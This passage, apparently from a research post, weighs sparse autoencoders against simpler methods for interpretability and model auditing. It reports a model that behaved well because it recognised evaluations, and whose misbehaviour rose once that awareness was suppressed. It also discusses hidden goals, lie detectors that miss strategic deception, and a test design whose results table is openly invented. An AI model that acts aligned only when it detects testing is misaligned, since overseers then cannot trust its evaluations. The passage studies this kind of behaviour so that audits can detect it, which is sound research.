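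The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release is a good example of partial understanding being useful, but not of SAEs being the best tool. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind says that SAEs did no better than this simple method. (It also notes that such a direction could itself contain something that causes misbehaviour, though it doubts that this happened here.)

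Learned features were more useful when Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491, because they showed that the model had begun working out the answer before it used the tool. A probe for numbers ending in 91 could presumably have shown the same thing, but someone would first have had to suspect that such a probe was worth training.

SAEs can also reveal problems in datasets. A latent for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this difference before running the comparison described above. Removing it helped the linear probe too, so their results slightly understate the value of the SAE. They think they might have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

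Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem through a latent for punctuation. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. But when they ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have given them the same clue. In cases like these, the SAE may save time without finding anything that other methods would miss.

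In another dataset, they found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the official labels. Three language models then judged a sample of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the labels in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote much more often than an ordinary classifier did, presumably because the latent hadn't learned from the wrong labels. But over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

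### What success and failure on tasks can show

A method can be useful even if it doesn't help us understand the model. Lindsey's team could change how Sonnet 4.5 behaved without knowing in any detail how it recognised that it was being tested. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post, argues that when researchers judge interpretability against methods that don't look inside the model, only work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it produces understanding. Leo Gao argues for ambitious interpretability out of a similar worry that a method we don't understand may stop working on future models.

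Google DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a hidden goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. This seems right for the behaviour being tested, but the task must be well chosen. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such lies but miss real strategic deception.

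Failure on a task doesn't show that the features are false either. The latent for "living room" failed because the task also required the French phrase, but it may correspond exactly to something in the model that responds to the English one. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might help only slightly with classification. A dictionary could therefore be accurate without being the best tool for any of the tasks researchers have tried. But this defence needs other evidence that the dictionary is accurate, and high explained variance isn't enough.

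The hardest problem in using SAEs for discovery is knowing what they miss. *Methodological disaster zone*, whose author helped to create AxBench, points out that nobody has shown that SAEs reliably find the most general or most common concepts in a model. Five surprising discoveries would each be a good reason to use SAEs, but they wouldn't show whether the SAEs had missed five others or 5,000.

Researchers can estimate how much a method misses by planting things for auditors to find, as in the auditing game. Even if auditors found 20 out of 20 planted goals, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). The estimate would also apply only to goals like the planted ones. A goal that developers add by finetuning on special documents may be easier to find than one a model acquires in ordinary training.

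### A fair test

A fair test of discovery could extend Kantamneni and colleagues' method from classification to auditing. Suppose researchers prepare 100 models with different hidden goals and 100 without any. Several equally skilled teams examine them with the same time and budget. One group of teams has every tool except SAEs, and another has SAEs as well. A third gets a dictionary with random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on some standard scores. The results might look like this:

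| Tools | Hidden goals found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except SAEs | 55 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Everything, plus a random dictionary | 60 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Everything, plus an SAE | 75 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

In this invented example, the teams with SAEs find 20 more goals than those without, and about 15 of those seem to depend on what the SAEs learned. If only 20 models had hidden goals, and the teams found 11 without SAEs and 15 with them, the difference could easily be luck. Teams should have to state each goal precisely and confirm it without relying on the latent that suggested it. The budget should also include the cost of training the SAE, though researchers could spread that cost across all its uses.

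For a known concept such as harmful intent, the test can be simpler. Researchers would choose the tasks and competing methods in advance, put as much effort into improving those methods as into the SAE, and test everything on unfamiliar data. An SAE doesn't have to outperform the other methods most of the time to be worth having, as long as practitioners can tell beforehand when to use it.

In both kinds of test, how much better an SAE has to be depends on how serious a failure would be. An SAE that suggests one good hypothesis they would otherwise have missed could be enough for a team looking for ideas about headlines. But a team deciding whether to release a model would also need to know about the 25 hidden goals that nobody found, including whether they had anything in common.
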